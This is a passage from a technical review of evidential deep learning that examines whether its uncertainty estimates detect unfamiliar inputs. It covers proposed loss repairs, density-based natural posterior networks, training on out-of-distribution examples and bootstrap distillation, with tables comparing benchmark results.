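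A correlation between uncertainty and error is not a substitute. Tan and colleagues warn that the Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so it can be high even if a method gives low uncertainties to predictions with large errors. Suppose a method ranks 1,000 errors perfectly, except that it gives the 20 largest errors the 20 lowest uncertainties. The correlation is still 0.88, which is higher than the 0.81 for the crystals in the previous section.

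Errors on familiar data are weak evidence about errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the user also needs to test inputs with a known shift. The approach of Pasini and colleagues works even without an outside dataset. For example, a bone-age team could train one network on all its X-rays and another without children under three, then compare the two on those children. If leaving them out raises the error but not the epistemic value, low values are unsafe to rely on for that shift. If it raises neither, the low value was correct but can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The team should repeat this with several groups, including some that the remaining data are unlikely to help predict, because any method could look safe if tested only on easy groups.

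Retraining with new random seeds tests whether a low value depends on the data or on the initial weights. The general shape of the epistemic curve stayed the same across the 50 cubic networks that Meinert and colleagues trained, but a user's network may behave differently. If ν for the same X-ray is 10,000 in one network and 0.1 in the next, neither number measures evidence. The team should also check whether the same inputs have the lowest values each time. Stable values can still be wrong, as they were for the classifiers in the experiments by Jürgens and colleagues.

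The retrained networks also form an ensemble, so comparing their predictions can reveal a falsely low value even when the target is unknown. Suppose two networks predict 100 and 130 months for an elbow X-ray, each with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1 months. Whatever the child's true bone age is, at least one prediction is wrong by 15 months or more. When networks disagree strongly but their epistemic values are low, some of those values must be far too low.

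Agreement between networks proves much less, because they can share the same mistake. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) illustrates this with a one-dimensional regression problem. The intervals from an ensemble, dropout and a Bayesian neural network all widened outside the training data, which was enough to detect the unfamiliar inputs. But a significant part of the true curve lay outside the intervals.

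An ensemble's uncertainty is also not necessarily more reliable than an evidential network's when the two differ. In *Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a modified evidential network predicted the forces between atoms in liquid water. It made fewer confident but wrong predictions than an ensemble whose uncertainties had been rescaled by a single factor. In the flow study, the members of the mismatched ensemble disagreed for a reason unrelated to the input. Errors on shifted data with known targets should determine which method to trust.

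Training five networks for these checks takes as much compute as training an ensemble, but the team only has to do it during testing. If the checks confirm the low values, the team can then use a single evidential network and keep the fast predictions that made the method attractive.

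## Attempts to make the evidential estimate reliable

Since 2020, researchers have proposed many changes to evidential learning. Some help the network learn from training examples it would otherwise neglect, which mainly improves its predictions. Others change how the network assigns evidence to inputs unlike its training data. OOD detection requires this second kind of change, but it has mostly been tested on classifiers.

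### Examples the network stops learning from

The softplus function in the evidential head can nearly stop training from changing an output that is close to its lower limit. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for α, which is 1 plus the softplus of a raw output z_α. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_α always contains the factor 1 − e^(−(α−1)), which is 0.63 at α = 2 but only 0.01 at α = 1.01. The aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties both have α − 1 in the denominator, so training has the least effect on α where the reported uncertainty is highest. The problem can occur in practice, since Tan and colleagues saw training push α − 1 towards zero on the organic molecules.

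Ye and colleagues add a term to the loss, with its own weight λ₁:

L_U = −|y − γ| log(e^(α−1) − 1).

The logarithm in L_U equals z_α, so the slope of L_U with respect to z_α is −|y − γ| even when α is close to 1. L_U raises α fastest where errors are largest, whereas the evidence regulariser lowers α in proportion to the same errors. When α is large, the two terms sum to about (λ − λ₁)|y − γ|α, so the total loss can fall without limit as α grows if λ₁ is greater than λ. Ye and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates fail when λ₁ is either too small or too large.

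They tested the change on the cubic curve and on depth estimation, in some runs starting the networks with α close to 1. In those runs, the standard network's uncertainty stayed high everywhere, while the modified network recovered. With an ordinary start, the modified network's calibration error on indoor images was 0.029, against 0.137 for the standard network. But Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the standard network on this task, so most of the improvement is due to an unusually poor baseline result.

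Ye and colleagues also repeated the test on rooms and streets. They conclude that their network separates the two better, but they show only entropy plots and give no AUROC. Their new term does not contain ν, so it leaves the split between noise and ignorance as poorly determined as before.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, blame inaccurate predictions on ν. The slope of L_NLL in the prediction γ has the size

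(2α + 1)ν|y − γ| / (ν(y − γ)² + 2β(1 + ν)).

If ν goes to zero while β stays the same, the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction also goes to zero. When a difficult example causes a large error, training lowers ν, and the prediction then hardly improves.

Learning stalls only when the predictive width w becomes very large, so a low ν alone is not enough. In terms of w, the slope is (2α + 1)|y − γ| / ((y − γ)² + 2αw²), which does not contain ν. An ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance has the same weakness, because its slope, |y − γ|/σ², also shrinks as the variance grows.

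Wu and colleagues add to the loss the squared error divided by the total predictive variance, and treat the variance as a constant when they compute the gradient. The derivative they print is that of the absolute error, not the squared error. The added gradient also shrinks as the variance grows, so it is weakest where it would help most. It acts only on γ, so any effect on the reported uncertainties is indirect.

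Oh and Shin (2021), in *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning*, add a squared error term to the loss that is not divided by the variance. Very large squared errors could disturb the training of the uncertainties, so they limit the slope of this term when the likelihood term is reducing the evidence. Their stated aim is to improve accuracy without interfering with the uncertainty estimates.

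The table compares root-mean-square errors on six of the nine small benchmark datasets. Ye and colleagues ran the networks in the third and fourth columns, and the last two columns come from Wu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Standard evidential network | L_NLL only | Ye and colleagues | Oh and Shin | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 3.04 | 2.67 |
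| Concrete strength | 5.85 | 5.76 | 5.74 | 5.60 | 5.82 |
| Energy use | 2.06 | 1.93 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| Power plant | 4.23 | 3.01 | 3.02 | 4.03 | 3.02 |
| Protein | 4.64 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 4.73 | 4.18 |
| Yacht | 1.57 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 1.49 |

A network with no regulariser was about as accurate as the one with Ye and colleagues' new term. But in the cubic experiment, the epistemic value outside the training data fell to zero as the regulariser weakened. A team that chose its loss using these benchmarks might therefore choose one that ruins OOD detection. Wu and colleagues did not test their own method or Oh and Shin's on OOD inputs.

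### Evidence from the density of features

None of these losses gives the network a reason to report little evidence for a photograph of a tulip. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, address this by tying the evidence to how common an input's features are in the training data. An encoder first compresses the input into a short list of features, z. A linear layer predicts the target's distribution from z, and a normalizing flow, a type of network that represents a probability density, estimates the density p(z). The evidence for the input is

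n = N × p(z),

where N is a fixed budget. For a Gaussian target, the total evidence sets both counts of virtual observations: ν equals this total and α equals half of it. A probability density must integrate to one, so the network can raise the evidence for hand X-rays only by lowering it elsewhere. A standard head has no such constraint and can output a large ν for every input.

The network then combines its prediction with a default value, or prior, weighting each by its evidence. Suppose the prior is a bone age of 100 months with an evidence of 1, and the network predicts 150 months for both a hand X-ray and a tulip. If the evidence n is 99 for the hand and 0.01 for the tulip, the final predictions are 149.5 months for the hand and about 100.5 months, close to the default, for the tulip.

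This design also helps with noisy inputs. If the training rooms contain many mirrors, mirror features are common, so the network can assign mirrors high evidence even though their depth labels are noisy. With the standard loss, the errors caused by that noise would push ν down.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the evidence approaches zero when almost any input is scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not cover ordinary photographs. The encoder may also give a tulip the same features as a hand, and then even a perfect density estimate would be high for the tulip. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, observed this in PostNet, an earlier density-based classifier by Charpentier and colleagues. They trained it with only two features so that they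 could plot them, and found that uncertainty was high in empty regions of the plot but the OOD images landed among the in-distribution images. A regression encoder could fail in the same way, because training rewards it only for keeping information that helps predict the target.

Charpentier and colleagues report highly competitive OOD detection on both regression and classification, and their method is one of the few repairs tested for this purpose. Later results on classifiers are inconsistent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested on pictures of house numbers, *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.862 for the method, while Shen and colleagues found 0.670 with one formula for epistemic uncertainty and 0.178 with another. The set-ups differ, but the result depends so much on the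 formula that the detector needs testing before use.

The method gives ν a clearer meaning than the standard head does, since ν reflects the density of features, but ν is still not a count of relevant examples. Charpentier and colleagues scale the budget N with the number of features, so collecting ten times as many X-rays would not by itself raise the evidence.

### Training on unfamiliar inputs

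A developer can also show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalise it for assigning evidence to them. The penalty measures how far the head's output is from a very uncertain prior. It doesn't require a target value, so it can be applied to inputs that lack one, such as tulips. For a problem with one input variable, such as the cubic curve, artificial inputs beyond the training interval are easy to generate. For images, choosing a suitable set is much harder.

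Shen and colleagues tested this approach on classifiers, with disappointing results. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, using images from the related CIFAR-100 collection as unfamiliar examples. The network's AUROC on four OOD datasets ranged from 0.73 to 0.80, while Belief Matching, an evidential classifier that uses no OOD images, scored between 0.87 and 0.99. In another test, they used CIFAR-100 for the familiar training examples and TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, for the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet images was only 0.616, even though the training data had included images from that collection.

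Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using averages over a group of examples, was part of the problem. Detection improved when Shen and colleagues removed it. They note that Malinin and colleagues had extended the approach to regression in 2020, but Shen and colleagues did not test a regression network themselves. In a standard regression head, a similar penalty would at least discourage high ν on inputs without targets, which the usual loss does not do.

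### Evidential learning as an energy-based detector

Shen and colleagues argue that evidential classifiers are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of ignorance. They prove that, under many evidential losses, a sufficiently flexible network outputs at each familiar input the beliefs someone would hold after 1/λ observations, however large the training set is. With λ = 0.0001, this is 10,000 observations, whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. In their experiments, epistemic uncertainty accordingly stayed almost constant as they added training data, although accuracy rose.

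Such a network can still detect unfamiliar inputs. An evidential classifier outputs a positive number for each class, and their sum is the total evidence. Shen and colleagues compare this sum to the score of an energy-based detector, a classifier trained to give low "energy" to familiar inputs and high energy to others. If the energy is minus the logarithm of the sum, then with ten classes and λ = 0.0001 it should be about −9.2 for familiar inputs, compared with −2.3 for an output equal to the prior. Detection works as long as unfamiliar inputs have higher energies than familiar ones, regardless of what the evidence means.

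To test this interpretation, they replaced the probabilistic loss with a simple squared error that pulls the logarithms of the outputs towards fixed targets. OOD detection was about as good as before, so the probability theory behind the original loss contributed little to it. Detection also improved as they lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, the full range they tested.

The theorem also covers the regression versions of the natural posterior network and of the method by Malinin and colleagues, but not the loss of Amini and colleagues. The cubic experiment showed that the advice to use a small λ does not apply to that loss either. The general argument does seem to apply to it. The Gaussian network that separated streets from rooms also detected unfamiliar images without measuring ignorance.

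### Learning from several networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the faults of evidential learning to its reliance on a single trained network, which cannot show how the predictions would change with different training data. They propose bootstrap distillation, which first trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data. A single evidential network is then trained to reproduce the spread of the 100 predictions at each training input.

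The resulting epistemic uncertainty correctly fell towards zero as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was about 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 for Belief Matching. The reported advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, where using more networks also helped most.

The same idea could solve the regression head's central problem, because each training input would come with 100 predicted means and noise levels instead of one target, which is enough to determine ν. Shen and colleagues did not test this. Even if it worked, the head would learn the correct spread only at the training inputs and would still have to extrapolate to a tulip. The 100 networks can make predictions for any image, so a developer could add unlabelled photographs to the distillation step, but would again have to choose which ones.

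A simpler option is to train several evidential networks and keep all of them. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) reports that a single PostNet did worse than a version that uses several models, and attributes this to a lack of diversity.

For regression, the law of total variance gives the epistemic variance of such an ensemble as the variance of the predictions γ plus the average of the networks' own epistemic variances. For the two networks in the previous section that predicted 100 and 130 months for the same elbow X-ray, the combined standard deviation is 15 months, so their disagreement corrects the falsely low individual values. If the individual values are too high because they include noise, the average is too high as well, and the ensemble cannot correct it. Using only the variance of the predictions avoids this problem but gives the same score as an ordinary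 ensemble.

The repairs differ in how much of the original speed advantage they keep.

| Repair | Networks to train | Networks run per prediction | Evidence on OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss term, Ye and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Regression: entropy plots for rooms and streets |
| Added loss term, Wu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | None |
| Natural posterior network | 1, including a density model | 1 | Regression and classification |
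| Penalty on OOD examples, as tested by Shen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Classification |
| Bootstrap distillation | 101 | 1 | Classification |
| Several evidential networks | Several | Several | Classification |

Bootstrap distillation keeps predictions fast but requires about twenty times as much training as an ensemble of five networks. That could suit a robot whose maker trains the network once and runs it on millions of frames. A hospital that reads a few hundred X-rays a day could more easily run the five networks.

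### Work from 2025 and 2026

The usual evidential classifier penalises evidence only for the wrong classes, so evidence for the correct class can grow without limit. Tang and colleagues try to prevent this by penalising evidence for all classes. They also compute evidence from the angle between an input's features and a learned prototype of each class. This sets a maximum on the evidence, and unusually large feature values alone cannot make it large.

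Classifiers trained on images of blood cells were tested on images of abdominal organs. The usual evidential classifier had an AUROC of 0.153, so it was generally more certain about the organs than about the blood cells. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 0.513 and the new method 0.775. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, the new method scored 0.936 and the ensemble 0.873. However, the single ordinary classifier in that comparison was only 83% accurate on CIFAR-10, which is low for its architecture, so the competing networks may have been poorly trained.

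A similar limit would be easy to add to a regression head. If ν could not exceed 100, the epistemic variance would always be at least a hundredth of the aleatoric variance. This would rule out near-zero values caused by a huge ν, but not those caused by a tiny predictive width. ν would also still be undetermined below the limit.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) also addresses examples that the network stops learning from. An evidential classifier trained on four handwritten digits learned only two of them. The other two had reached a region of zero evidence, where the loss no longer changes the network. The paper's remedy raises the evidence for the correct class, most strongly where total evidence is lowest.

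With five training images per class from CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.633 to 0.882. But the score was one minus the highest class probability, so the result does not show that the evidence itself became a better detector. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a broader family of evidential methods from Bayesian principles. Its OOD detection tests also use classifiers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

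These gains on small images may not carry over to more varied ones. *probly* (2026) tested many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, with three runs per method. Deep ensembles were clearly better at OOD detection than a single ordinary network, while a standard evidential classifier and PostNet were among the worst methods. PostNet's poor result suggests that tying evidence to feature density does not guarantee good detection on such images.

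The original regression loss of Amini and colleagues is still in use. *Trust It or Not* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in three-dimensional reconstructions from images, applies the loss, with its usual regulariser, to each of a point's three coordinates.
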